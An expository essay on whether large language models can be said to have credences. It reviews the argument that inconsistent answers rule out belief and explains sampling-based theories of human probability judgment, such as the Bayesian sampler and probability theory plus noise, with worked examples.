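# Sampling-Based Accounts of Belief and the Attribution of Credences to AI

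## Credences, coherence and the argument from inconsistent answers

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.8 that it will rain tomorrow is fairly confident of rain, while someone with a credence of 0.5 is undecided. Philosophers and psychologists developed the idea for people, and researchers now apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that researchers who attribute credences to these models generally mean it literally.

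One reason to doubt that language models have credences is that their answers are inconsistent. A model may answer the same question with 70% in one conversation and 85% in the next, or rate "A and B" as more probable than A alone. People make similar errors. Several theories in cognitive science, including the Bayesian sampler, propose that people judge probabilities by drawing a few mental samples, which can mislead them even when the underlying probabilities are coherent. It is harder to say whether this explanation also applies to language models, partly because they produce their answers very differently.

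### Credence, belief and report

On an older picture, a person either believes a proposition, disbelieves it or withholds judgment. Jackson, in *The Cognitive Science of Credence*, points out that this picture misses differences in confidence between beliefs. Jackson believes both "I will go to the gym later today" and "the sun will rise tomorrow", but has a credence of about 0.8 in the first and above 0.999 in the second.

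Philosophers disagree about how all-out belief relates to credence. According to the Lockean thesis, all-out belief is credence above some threshold. Some put the threshold at 1, some put it lower, and some let it rise with the stakes. Others deny that either attitude reduces to the other. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) apply the threshold idea to language models and estimate a separate threshold for each model and subject area.

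Wavering answers do not by themselves show that a person's credence has changed. Someone whose credence in a proposition is 0.5, and who has to answer yes or no, may well say yes on Monday and no on Tuesday with the same credence on both days.

A credence also differs from the number a person gives when asked for it. People round, and they pick a slightly different figure on another day. Keeling and Street suggest that a credence of 0.95 disposes a person to report figures near 0.95, so any single report is an unreliable guide to the credence.

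### Coherence, accuracy and the sure loss

A set of probabilities is coherent if its members agree with one another under the laws of probability. Most of the experiments on people and on language models turn on a few of these laws. The complement rule concerns a proposition and its denial:

P(A) + P(not-A) = 1

The conjunction rule concerns a proposition and a more specific one:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

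"A and B" cannot be more probable than A, because A is true in every situation where A and B are both true. Someone who judges "A and B" more probable than A commits the conjunction fallacy.

The law of total probability ties a direct judgment to a judgment by cases. Where P(X | Z) stands for the probability of X on the supposition that Z is true,

P(X) = P(Z) × P(X | Z) + P(not-Z) × P(X | not-Z)

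*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tests language models on the law of total probability, using items such as a news report from a source that may be careful or careless. Suppose the source is careful with probability 0.7, and the reported claim is true with probability 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.4 if it is careless. The claim then has probability (0.7 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.4) = 0.75. Anyone who accepts those inputs but gives the claim a probability of 0.6 is incoherent.

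Coherence and accuracy are different properties. A person who gives snow in Cairo tomorrow a credence of 0.9, and no snow 0.1, satisfies the complement rule but is badly wrong. Someone who gives rain 0.70 and no rain 0.32, when the best forecast gives 0.70 and 0.30, is incoherent but very nearly right. The two properties are linked because true probabilities always cohere, so if two estimates of the same quantity disagree, at least one must be off. Potash measured both properties in seven models and found that larger inconsistencies went with larger errors in every one (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62), in part for this arithmetical reason.

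The traditional argument that incoherence is irrational uses bets. Take a ticket that pays 1 unit if a proposition is true and nothing otherwise. On the betting interpretation that Jackson sets out, a person's credence in the proposition is the price at which they would either buy or sell the ticket. Let A be "the ferry will not sail tomorrow" and B be "there will be a storm tomorrow". Suppose someone has a credence of 0.21 in A and 0.29 in "A and B", perhaps because the storm makes the cancellation easy to picture. They will sell a ticket on A for 0.21 and buy a ticket on "A and B" for 0.29, which leaves them 0.08 out of pocket before either ticket is settled.

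| What happens | Owes on the ticket on A | Collects on the ticket on "A and B" | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both true | 1 | 1 | −0.08 |
| A true, B false | 1 | 0 | −1.08 |
| A false | 0 | 0 | −0.08 |

The person loses at least 0.08 whatever the weather, and could have worked this out in advance from the two credences alone. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

The argument assumes that people bet according to their credences, but they don't have to. Jackson repeats a counterexample from the philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek, in which a Zen monk is confident that the mountain across the valley is Everest but has no interest in betting on it because he is indifferent among all things. Still, the bets reveal a mistake that doesn't depend on gambling. The ticket on A pays whenever the ticket on "A and B" pays, and in some other cases too, so anyone who values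 it less is valuing the same prospects in two incompatible ways.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Keeling and Street describe the steps. The network takes in the prompt as a sequence of tokens and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary; a higher score means that the token is a likelier continuation. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. If token *k* has score *x*ₖ, its probability is

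pₖ = exp(xₖ / T) / Σᵢ exp(xᵢ / T)

where T is the temperature, a setting that the user or the operator chooses. Software then draws one token in a lottery weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and feeds the longer sequence back in. Given "Who directed Fight Club?", the first draw might be "David" and the next "Fincher".

Suppose a model can choose between only two tokens, "Yes" with a score of 2 and "No" with a score of 1. The probability of "Yes" is 0.73 at a temperature of 1, 0.88 at 0.5, and 0.62 at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the top token approaches 1, and as the temperature grows very large, all tokens become equally likely. Temperature is set outside the network and does not change its scores, but it does affect how consistent the answers are when a user asks the same question a hundred times.

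Random token sampling is the most obvious reason why one prompt can yield different answers. Its effects accumulate because each sampled token becomes part of the input for the next. Current models often reason at length before they answer, so an early token can change all the reasoning that follows. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured this effect in two models, Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2. For each case, they sampled five pieces of reasoning and asked for a probability several times after each one. Roughly half of the variation in the stated probabilities was associated with which piece of reasoning the model had produced.

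Greedy decoding removes random sampling by taking the most probable token each time. *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, a 2026 paper on run-to-run instability, cites earlier findings that outputs can still vary between identical requests, even on hosted services that users would expect to be deterministic.

The probability of the token "Yes" is not the model's credence, because a token is a piece of text and a credence concerns a proposition. "Sure" and "absolutely" affirm the same proposition as "Yes" but have their own probabilities. "Probably" and "perhaps" also have their own probabilities, even though these words already express a degree of confidence.

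### The argument from inconsistency

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel published an early and clear version of the case against model beliefs in a blog post, *How We Will Decide that Large Language Models Have Beliefs* (2023). He holds that to believe something is to be disposed to say it if asked, to act on it, and to feel surprise if it turns out false. Since nobody knows how to test a language model for feelings, he defines belief\*, which leaves experience out. A model has the belief\* that P if it consistently outputs P when asked, relies on P where P is relevant, rarely denies P, and draws the obvious inferences from it. A later journal version, *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, adds that these dispositions must be fairly stable unless new evidence against P comes in.

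Schwitzgebel concludes in both places that current models generally do not meet the conditions. He asked GPT-4 which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron and then, without explanation, technetium; the right answer is cobalt. In March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same question, and it named iron at the start of its reply and cobalt at the end. He wrote that a model he could talk into and out of a preference for waffles over eggs "doesn't have a stable 'opinion'".

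His post is about all-out belief, and mostly about its stability. The demand that probabilities be coherent has other sources. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein 2024) makes coherence one of four criteria for counting an internal state as belief-like, along with accuracy, uniformity and use. Smolin and Wilder, who do not endorse the sceptical conclusion, collect work in which models act differently when the same problem is framed differently, or state probabilities that violate the probability axioms. They say this might matter because, on one influential view, a system has beliefs only if we can predict its actions well by assuming that it is rational, and incoherence is evidence against that assumption.

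Put together, and made as strong as possible, the argument runs:

1. Anything that has beliefs or credences gives answers that are stable when a question is repeated or rephrased, and coherent across related questions.
2. The answers of language models are neither stable nor coherent.
3. Therefore language models have no beliefs or credences.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is much broader than Schwitzgebel's. He applies his test topic by topic and requires only that a model's answers be consistent enough for the purpose at hand. GPT-4 failed the test on cobalt but consistently answered that Paris is the capital of France, so he allowed that it may have the belief\* about Paris. Inconsistent answers about one topic are no evidence that a model has no beliefs at all.

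Premise 2 is also partly out of date. In Potash's tests of October 2026, the direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed on average by less than two percentage points from what their answers by cases implied. Other models did much worse. Anyone who asserts the premise today has to specify the model and the kind of question.

Premise 1 faces a more basic difficulty. Early writers on credence assumed that credences are coherent by definition, but Jackson reports that epistemologists have largely given this up. Many of them regard coherence as a requirement on rational credences and accept that people have irrational ones. The sure-loss bet fits this view, since it shows a mistake in credences that the ferry passenger really has. Yamin and colleagues (2026) make a similar allowance for AI systems in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, noting that a decision maker can truthfully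 hold beliefs that do not form a valid probability distribution. A defender of premise 1 can fall back on the weaker claim that a believer must be coherent *to some degree*, which is plausible but leaves open how much incoherence is too much.

### Three kinds of inconsistency

"Inconsistent" covers several faults that need different explanations. One is that a model may give different answers to the same prompt in separate conversations. Random sampling of tokens is enough to cause this, so a certain amount of variation is weak evidence about what the model represents.

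Answers can also vary with the wording of a question. Keeling and Street observe that "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" can give different token probabilities, so the difference exists before any token is sampled. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) separates the effects of wording and sampling by grouping prompts into families of four with the same task logic and running each prompt six times. Among the twelve best of 18 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had exactly one failing prompt, while the model solved the other three on all six runs. Different models often failed on the same prompt. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version. That version accounted for 78 failed runs and the other three together for 11, a concentration that random sampling alone would not produce.

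A model's answers to logically related questions can also be inconsistent, as when its probabilities for A and not-A don't sum to 1. This is incoherence in the strict sense, but unstable answers can look the same, because two related answers will seldom fit exactly if each one varies. To tell them apart, Potash asked some items in three wordings and checked whether the discrepancy persisted. The average discrepancy was the same size for GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, about 6.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. GLM's discrepancies mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, while much of Gemini's persisted. Asking again and averaging would therefore help with GLM but would not remove Gemini's incoherence. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found frequent violations of coherence when related questions came in separate conversations, but stronger models were mostly coherent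 within a single dialogue, where their earlier answers are part of the input.

Giving way under pressure is a different fault, because the user adds new text, and bad reasons, between one answer and the next. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) argued with 16 models over plain facts, and got some of them to accept that Barcelona is the capital of Spain by insisting that friends trust each other. Sokol and colleagues conclude only that the models did not treat these facts as core beliefs, which leaves open whether they have beliefs at all.

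The usual reply to the argument from inconsistency is that people show all three faults. They give different estimates on different days, they respond to the phrasing of a question, and they commit the conjunction fallacy. Schwitzgebel concedes that human believers are far from consistent. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), a blog dialogue signed "Jessica", an audience rejects talk of model "beliefs", and the speaker replies that the probabilities people report often break the axioms too. If people have credences despite these inconsistencies, premise 1 is false.

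The reply so far is only a comparison between humans and chatbots, which could be used to argue that both have beliefs or that neither does. One commenter under Jessica's post accepted the comparison and concluded that chatbots have no beliefs and that, arguably, humans have none either. Anyone defending human credences against this conclusion has to explain what a person's credence is when their answers vary and conflict, and how a coherent state of mind could produce those answers. The sampling theories offer such an account for people.

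## Theory: how a few samples and a prior produce incoherent judgments

### Counting mental samples

*The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) introduces its theory with the example of a coconut shy, a stall at English village fairs where visitors throw balls at a coconut on a stick. Hardly anyone could calculate the chance of knocking the coconut off with one throw, but most people can remember earlier throws or imagine new ones. Zhu and colleagues assume that people have an internal model of the game that fixes a coherent set of probabilities. People cannot look these probabilities up, so they can only run the model or search their memory for outcomes. Each remembered or imagined throw is a sample, and the underlying probability p of an event is the share of samples that would contain it in the very long run.

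The obvious way to turn samples into a judgment is to report the relative frequency, which is S/N for S successes among N samples. A person's judgments are then coherent if they all use the same samples. Suppose someone imagines four throws, and the ball hits the coconut in three and knocks it off in two of those three. They give 0.75 to a hit, 0.50 to a hit that knocks the coconut off, and 0.25 to a hit that leaves it standing, and the last two add up to the first.

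People probably do not keep the same samples in mind from one question to the next. If they imagine fresh throws each time, their answers will seldom be coherent on any one occasion. But the errors are unbiased, so the average of S/N over many occasions is p. Since the underlying probabilities are coherent, the averages are too.

Relative frequency gives extreme estimates when samples are few. A single sample can only yield 0 or 1. With five samples and an underlying probability of 0.10, a person finds no successes 59% of the time and has to judge the event impossible. Someone who has lost the lottery every week would have to conclude that winning is impossible. More samples would fix this, but it takes a great many. Zhu and colleagues cite Jacob Bernoulli's calculation that more than 25,000 samples are needed for odds of 1,000 to 1 that an estimate lies within 0.02 of the true probability.

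### The Bayesian sampler

Zhu and colleagues propose that people temper what they find in a small sample with a prior, which is a distribution over the values that p might have before any samples come in. They use the symmetric Beta distribution, Beta(β, β), whose density at p is proportional to

p^(β−1) × (1−p)^(β−1)

When β is 1, every value of p is equally likely. When β is above 1, the distribution peaks at 0.5, and when β is below 1, it is U-shaped, with values near 0 and 1 most likely.

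Bayes' rule says how to combine the prior with the samples: multiply it by the probability of the samples for each value of p. The probability of a sequence with S successes and N−S failures is p^S × (1−p)^(N−S). Multiplying simply adds the exponents, so the result is another Beta distribution, Beta(S+β, N−S+β). On the Bayesian sampler, the person reports the mean of this distribution:

judgment = (S + β) / (N + 2β)

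This is the relative frequency after adding β imaginary successes and β imaginary failures. With β = 1, a single successful throw gives a judgment of 2/3, whereas the relative frequency is 1.

Statisticians have long disputed the choice of β. Thomas Bayes suggested β = 1, and Harold Jeffreys later proposed 0.5. As β approaches zero, the formula turns into relative frequency, so using relative frequency amounts to adopting an odd prior on which every event is either certain or impossible. Zhu and colleagues also estimated β empirically, using data on how often phrases such as "doubtful" and "fair chance" occur in a large collection of British English and the numbers people attach to those phrases. The best-fitting value was β = 0.27. This gives a U-shaped prior, which favours extreme probabilities but still moves judgments toward the middle. For example, one success out of one gives 1.27/1.54,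 or 0.82, rather than 1.

The average judgment follows directly. If the samples are independent, S has a mean of Np and a variance of Np(1−p). Putting these into the formula gives

mean = (Np + β) / (N + 2β) = (1−2d)p + d, where d = β / (N + 2β)

variance = Np(1−p) / (N + 2β)²

Average judgments shift toward 0.5 in proportion to the underlying probability's distance from 0.5, a pattern psychologists call conservatism. The shrinkage constant d sets the size of the shift. An event with an underlying probability of 0 receives an average judgment of d, and one with a probability of 1 receives 1−d. With β = 1, d is 0.33 for one sample, 0.14 for five and 0.01 for a hundred, so the effect fades as the sample grows.

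The simple version of the prior uses a single β for convenience, but the prior need not be symmetric. Two unequal parameters would pull judgments toward a value other than 0.5. *Capturing Asymmetric Bias in Probability Judgements*, by Tee, Sundh and colleagues, reports experiments in which people showed such a pull.

### Giving up coherence for accuracy

The adjustment is meant to make judgments more accurate, which here means closer to the person's own underlying probability, whether or not that probability fits the world. Suppose underlying probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the person draws one sample for each judgment, the average squared error is 1/6 for relative frequency and 1/18 for the Bayesian sampler with β = 1. With five samples, the errors are 1/30 and 1/42, so the Bayesian sampler loses most of its advantage.

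These are averages over all events, and the adjustment makes some judgments worse. For an event with an underlying probability of 0.01, five samples and β = 1 give a typical error of 0.14, compared with 0.04 for relative frequency. Someone who mostly judges rare events needs a different prior.

The adjustment makes the person's judgments incoherent. Suppose the person imagines a single throw, in which the ball hits the coconut and knocks it off. With β = 1, they give 2/3 to a hit, 2/3 to a hit that knocks the coconut off and 1/3 to a hit that leaves it standing. The last two should add up to 2/3, but they add up to 1. Asking the person again on other days and averaging the answers would not remove the incoherence, because the adjustment biases both of the small probabilities upward.

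Zhu and colleagues think this drawback is minor, because a person who draws new samples for each question will be incoherent on almost every occasion anyway. They concede that relative frequency is coherent on average, and that someone who uses the Bayesian sampler is therefore easier to exploit, for instance with the kind of bets used in a Dutch book.

More awkwardly, sampling with a prior doesn't have to cause average incoherence. Two events A and B can combine in four ways: both happen, only A, only B, or neither. A careful statistician would put one prior over the four combinations, adding β imaginary samples to each. "A and B" then starts with β imaginary successes out of 4β, while A starts with 2β out of 4β, since it covers two of the combinations. Judgments made this way are coherent on average if they all use the same number of samples. The Bayesian sampler instead starts every event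 at β out of 2β, as though a conjunction were as likely in advance as either of its parts. These priors contradict one another, because if "A and B" and "A and not-B" each have a flat prior, A cannot have one too.

Zhu and colleagues consider this alternative, called a Dirichlet prior, but reject it because people's average judgments are incoherent. They suggest that people settle for the cruder prior because it is often unclear whether an event is simple or compound. For example, winning at the coconut shy could mean knocking the coconut off, or knocking it off without breaking it. People would have to settle this before they could assign imaginary samples under a Dirichlet prior, but not under the cruder one. This explanation is plausible but a conjecture. The cruder prior also qualifies the claim that people are coherent underneath. On this theory, people sample from coherent probabilities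 but correct their samples with incoherent assumptions.

### Probability theory plus noise

An older theory arrives at the same averages without any prior. *Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012) proposes that a person judges the probability of A by going through episodes in memory and counting those that contain A. Each episode is marked 1 if A happened and 0 if it did not, and the person has the same small chance d of misreading either mark. *Probability Theory Plus Noise* (Costello and Watts, 2018) describes a version in which the person draws a random sample of events, which may be imagined, so the theory also covers things that have never happened.

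A sampled event counts as an A in two cases. It may be an A that the person reads correctly, which has probability (1−d)p, or something else that the person misreads as an A, which has probability d(1−p). Together these give

(1−d)p + d(1−p) = (1−2d)p + d

The person then reports the relative frequency of events counted as A, so this is also the average judgment.

Symmetrical errors bias judgments of rare events upward because there are more non-instances to mistake for instances than instances to miss. Suppose 10 out of 100 events are As and the error rate d is 0.1. The person reads 9 of the 10 As correctly and mistakes 9 of the other 90 events for As, for a count of 18. The judgment is therefore 0.18 on average when the underlying probability is 0.10.

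The formula for the mean has the same form as the Bayesian sampler's, and the two theories predict the same mean whenever the chance of a misreading equals β/(N + 2β). Both treat conjunctions ("A and B") and disjunctions ("A or B") like any other event, so they agree on the averages for those too. Researchers therefore cannot distinguish the two theories using only average judgments of such events.

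The two models still give very different accounts of d. It measures a defect of memory in probability theory plus noise, but in the Bayesian sampler it measures a sensible correction that shrinks as the sample grows. The Bayesian sampler therefore predicts that someone who takes the time to draw more samples will become less biased. Probability theory plus noise predicts that their answers will become steadier but stay just as biased, because each additional event is equally likely to be misread.

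### Why some sums cancel and others don't

A probabilistic identity is an expression that adds and subtracts probabilities and must equal zero if they are coherent. Costello and Watts realised that identities make a good test of their theory, because it predicts how far each one should be from zero without requiring knowledge of a person's underlying probabilities.

The addition law is the best-known case:

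P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

If we replace each probability in the identity with the average judgment, (1−2d)P + d, the terms with (1−2d) add up to zero because they are the original identity multiplied by a constant. This leaves one d for every term with a plus sign, minus one d for every term with a minus sign. The addition law has two of each, so these cancel, and a person whose four judgments are all biased should still satisfy the law on average.

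If there is one more positive term than negative terms, d is left over, and if there are two more, 2d is left over.

| Identity | Positive and negative terms | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 2 and 2 | 0 |
| P(A and B) + P(A and not-B) − P(A) | 2 and 1 | d |
| P(A and B) + P(A and not-B) + P(B and not-A) − P(A or B) | 3 and 1 | 2d |

Suppose an event A has an underlying probability of 0.10, which splits into 0.08 for "A and B" and 0.02 for "A and not-B". With five samples and β = 1, d is 1/7. The average judgments are 0.214 for A, 0.200 for "A and B" and 0.157 for "A and not-B". The judgments for the two parts add up to 0.357, which exceeds the judgment for A by exactly 1/7.

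The same reasoning applies to an event split into any number of exclusive parts. When people judge the probabilities of death from heart attack, from cancer and from other natural causes, their figures usually add up to more than their figure for death from natural causes, a pattern psychologists call subadditivity. With n parts, both theories predict an average excess of (n−1)d, so each additional part should add d. The theories also predict an exception for complements. Judgments of A and not-A should add up to 1 on average, because the smaller shifts up by as much as the larger shifts down.

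Costello and Watts use the cancellations to argue against the view that people judge probabilities by rules of thumb unrelated to probability theory. Such rules might well bias each of the four judgments in the addition law, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if the four biases cancelled for one pair of events after another. This is a good argument against rules of thumb in general, but it gives no reason to prefer probability theory plus noise to the Bayesian sampler, which predicts the same cancellations.

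### Conditional probabilities

The theories part company over conditional probabilities, such as the probability of ice on a day with frost. In probability theory plus noise, the person samples days, reads off for each day whether there was frost and whether there was ice, and divides the number of days read as both by the number read as frosty. Both readings are subject to error, and the average judgment of A given B comes to

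[(1−2d)² P(A and B) + d(1−2d)(P(A) + P(B)) + d²] / [(1−2d)P(B) + d]

Zhu and colleagues object that this procedure is wasteful. To judge how a child would do at the coconut shy if the coconuts were large and firmly fixed on their sticks, someone would have to imagine throws of every sort and discard nearly all of them because they don't meet that condition. In the Bayesian sampler, people imagine only cases that meet the condition, then adjust the result in the usual way. The average judgment is (1−2d)P(A|B) + d.

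Suppose that frost has an underlying probability of 0.20, and that ice has a probability of 0.80 on frosty days and 0.05 on other days. The overall probability of ice is then also 0.20. With d = 0.1, the two theories give these averages:

| Judgment | Underlying probability | Bayesian sampler | Probability theory plus noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frost | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Ice | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
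| Ice, given frost | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Ice, given no frost | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Ice, worked out by cases | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.26 |

The last row applies the law of total probability to the average judgments above it. In probability theory plus noise the result equals the direct judgment of ice, 0.26, however large the errors are. The person may misread many days, but still puts each day down as frosty or not and as icy or not, and the resulting counts obey the laws of probability among themselves. In the Bayesian sampler the two routes differ by 0.04. The general formula for the difference is

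d(1−2d) × [P(A|B) + P(A|not-B) − 2P(A)]

This is zero if A and B are independent. If they tend to occur together, it is positive when both are improbable, as with ice and frost, and negative when both are probable.

So the laws that involve conditional probabilities can help choose between the theories, as long as the events depend strongly on each other. However, this test mainly compares assumptions about how people handle conditions, and has little to do with noise or priors as such. Zhu and colleagues point out that someone could imagine only frosty days, as in the Bayesian sampler, and then misread some of them. This hybrid gives the same averages as the Bayesian sampler for every judgment in the table. Powell (2023) reanalysed Zhu and colleagues' data in *Comparing Probabilistic Accounts of Probability Judgments* and favoured this kind of hybrid.

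### The spread of the answers

The variation between a person's answers might distinguish noise from a prior, even if averages cannot. In *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments*, Sundh, Zhu and colleagues worked out what each theory implies when people answer the same question several times.

The two models differ most clearly when an event's underlying probability is zero. In the Bayesian sampler, no sample contains the event, and the person adds the same imaginary successes each time. The answer is therefore always d, so the mean is above zero but the variance is still zero. In probability theory plus noise, the person occasionally misreads a sample, and the number of misreadings varies from one judgment to the next, so a mean above zero always comes with some variance.

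Write m for the mean judgment of an event. In probability theory plus noise, the number of samples counted as the event behaves like the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin that lands heads with probability m, so

variance = m(1−m) / N

In the Bayesian sampler, p equals (m−d)/(1−2d). Substituting this into the earlier formula for the variance gives

variance = m(1−m) / N − d(1−d) / N

Both formulas give an arch when plotted against the mean, m, with the peak at 0.5. In probability theory plus noise, the arch reaches zero at m = 0 and m = 1. The prior in the Bayesian sampler moves those points inward to d and 1−d. Plotted against m(1−m) instead, each arch becomes a straight line with a slope of 1/N. The line passes through the origin in probability theory plus noise and meets the vertical axis below zero in the Bayesian sampler.

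Researchers can therefore fit a line to a person's repeated answers without knowing the underlying probabilities, then estimate the number of samples from the slope and work out d and β from the intercept. Typing errors and misunderstandings add variance, which pushes the line up, so a negative intercept is difficult to explain without some adjustment after sampling. Theories in which people apply a fixed rule and then make random slips predict roughly the same variance at every mean, rather than an arch.

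The 2012 version of probability theory plus noise also implies no arch, because it assumes that the person goes through every stored episode. The only variation then comes from misreadings, and its size is the same for all events. Only the versions in which people draw a sample imply an arch.

The two theories also allow different ranges of answers. With five samples and β = 1, the Bayesian sampler allows only six answers, from 1/7 to 6/7, whereas a person who misreads samples can still answer 0 or 1. Real answers vary more than either theory strictly permits, because people round their figures and make mistakes when reporting them.

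### The conjunction fallacy, worked through

Suppose A has an underlying probability of 0.10 and "A and B" has a slightly lower one, 0.08. A person judges the probability of each with the Bayesian sampler, using β = 1 and five fresh samples for each judgment.

The average judgments are 0.21 for A and 0.20 for the conjunction, which is the right order, but on any one occasion the order depends on chance. If the samples for A contain no success and those for "A and B" contain one, the person answers 1/7 for A and 2/7 for the conjunction, and so commits the conjunction fallacy. Overall, the person rates the conjunction higher about 22% of the time, rates A higher about 29% of the time, and gives both the same answer the remaining 49%.

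So sampling alone produces the fallacy fairly often, but as long as people treat both questions alike, the conjunction gets the higher estimate at most half the time. Costello and Watts derive the same 50% ceiling for their original theory. In the best-known demonstration, by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, more than 80% of participants committed the fallacy in some conditions. Costello and Watts reply that more careful studies usually find rates between 10% and 50%, but they also call the assumption of equal error for simple and compound events somewhat unrealistic.

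The Bayesian sampler can get past the ceiling only if it also assumes that people draw fewer samples for conjunctions and disjunctions than for simple events. Suppose the person in the example still draws five samples for A, but only two for "A and B". The possible answers for the conjunction are now 1/4, 2/4 and 3/4. The average judgment of the conjunction is (2 × 0.08 + 1)/4 = 0.29, while the average for A is still 0.21. The person rates the conjunction higher than A about 65% of the time.

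Most of these reversals happen when neither set of samples contains a success, which is the case about half the time. Five failures are fairly good evidence that A is improbable, so the person answers 1/7. Two failures are weaker evidence against the conjunction, so the person answers 1/4. Each answer is reasonable for someone who starts from a flat prior and has seen only those samples, but together they break the conjunction rule.

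Unequal sample sizes also affect the average answers. If each question gets five samples, averaging over many repetitions would eventually put A above "A and B", although the averages would still violate other probability identities. If A gets five samples and "A and B" gets two, the averages are in the wrong order, and more repetitions make the error clearer instead of correcting it.

Under this assumption, fallacy rates above one half should occur only with improbable events. If the underlying probabilities are 0.90 for A and 0.88 for "A and B", the smaller sample pulls the conjunction further down toward 0.5, and the average judgments are 0.79 and 0.69. Probable events should produce the mirror image, in which people rate "A or B" below B alone. With 0.90 for B and 0.92 for "A or B", the arithmetic is the same as before, and the reversal again occurs about 65% of the time.

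Zhu and colleagues give two reasons for the extra assumption that people draw fewer samples when judging compound events. To find out whether a sample counts as "A and B", a person has to check it for two things, which presumably takes longer and leaves time for fewer samples. People's judgments of conjunctions and disjunctions also vary more than their judgments of simple events, as one would expect with smaller samples. Probability theory plus noise has a matching assumption, added after the original version, that people misread compound events more often than simple ones, and it gives the same average judgments. With these assumptions, average judgments in both theories no longer satisfy the addition law exactly, except where P(A) and P(B) add up to 1.

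Neither consideration determines how many fewer samples people draw, so researchers fit that number to the data. Without this parameter, the theory could not explain the high fallacy rates. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge the gap and suggest deriving sample sizes from the mental effort each operation takes.

People commit the conjunction fallacy more often when they choose which of two statements is more probable than when they give numbers. This is puzzling because people who are choosing could use one set of samples for both statements, which would make the fallacy impossible, since every sample that contains "A and B" also contains A. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people remember only a summary of their samples, so they have to start again for the second statement, and that having to produce an exact figure makes them draw more samples. Both suggestions fit the facts, but the theory does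 not predict them.

### Where the sampling starts

Biased samples are a second source of incoherence. So far we have assumed that events appear in samples in proportion to their underlying probabilities, but often they don't.

Tversky and Kahneman asked people how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel would end in "-ing", and how many would have "n" as the sixth letter. People gave a higher number for the "-ing" words, although every such word also has "n" as its sixth letter. It is easier to search memory for words by their ending than by the position of a single letter, so people find more examples of the narrower category. Explaining this result requires neither a prior nor a difference in the number of samples attempted.

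Unpacking effects have a similar explanation. "Bottles made of glass", "baby bottles and other bottles made of glass" and "shampoo bottles and other bottles made of glass" all describe the same set of things. People judge the plain description less probable than one that mentions a typical example (baby bottles, in the original study) and more probable than one that mentions an atypical example (shampoo bottles).

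This makes sense if people do not draw their samples independently. When people list animals from memory, neighbouring names tend to be related. Many methods in computational statistics also draw related samples in succession. Markov chain Monte Carlo, the most widely used family, moves from one possibility to another nearby, and over a long run it visits each possibility in proportion to its probability. It is attractive as a theory of the mind because it never needs to survey all the possibilities at once. A short run, however, stays close to where it began. If the question mentions a typical example, the search starts among probable cases and finds many of them, but if it mentions an atypical one, the search starts far from those cases and may stop before it reaches them.

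A symmetric prior moves every judgment toward 0.5 by an amount that depends only on p and the number of samples, but a starting point can move a judgment either way, depending on how the question is worded. A person can therefore give different answers to two phrasings of one proposition even though their underlying probability for it never changes, and asking again in the same words and averaging the answers will not remove the difference. *Noise in Cognition* lists both the starting point and the correction for small samples among the systematic biases to expect from a brain that can draw only a few samples. Both effects would disappear with enough samples.

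### The autocorrelated Bayesian sampler

*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) combines the two sources in one model and extends it beyond probability judgments. "Autocorrelated" means that each sample depends on the ones before it. In the paper's running example, a cloud of 24 dots flashes on a screen. The viewer cannot count them and is left with a range of possible numbers, some more probable than others. Each sample is one of these numbers, such as 23 or 27.

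A person can use the same samples to answer many questions. The share of samples above 25, adjusted by a prior, gives their probability that there were more than 25 dots. The latest sample is their estimate of the number. If five samples are sorted by size, the second and fourth are the ends of a 60% confidence interval. When choosing between "more than 25" and "25 or fewer", the person picks the side with more samples, and the time they take depends on how many samples they needed.

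The model uses a fixed number of samples for probability judgments. For choices, the person keeps sampling until one answer leads by a set margin. Confidence in the choice is the share of samples in its favour, adjusted by the prior. Suppose the margin is two and the prior adds one imaginary sample to each side. A person who gets two samples for "more than 25" and none against stops at once, with a confidence of 3/4. A person who stops at four against two has a confidence of 5/8, and one who stops at six against four has a confidence of 7/12. Because the lead is the same in each case, a slow decision indicates mixed evidence. This accounts for the familiar finding that, on tasks of equal difficulty, people are less sure of the choices that took them longer.

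The prior also applies to questions with more than two possible answers. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" leads people to consider two answers, yes and no, so the prior pulls their judgment toward 1/2. "Will the hottest day of next week be Sunday?" brings seven days to mind, so the prior pulls toward 1/7. If all seven days are equally likely to be the hottest, five samples with one imaginary sample per option give an average judgment of 0.24 for the first question and 0.14 for the second. People's judgments shift in this direction. The wording of a question can therefore bias an answer through the prior as well as through the starting point.

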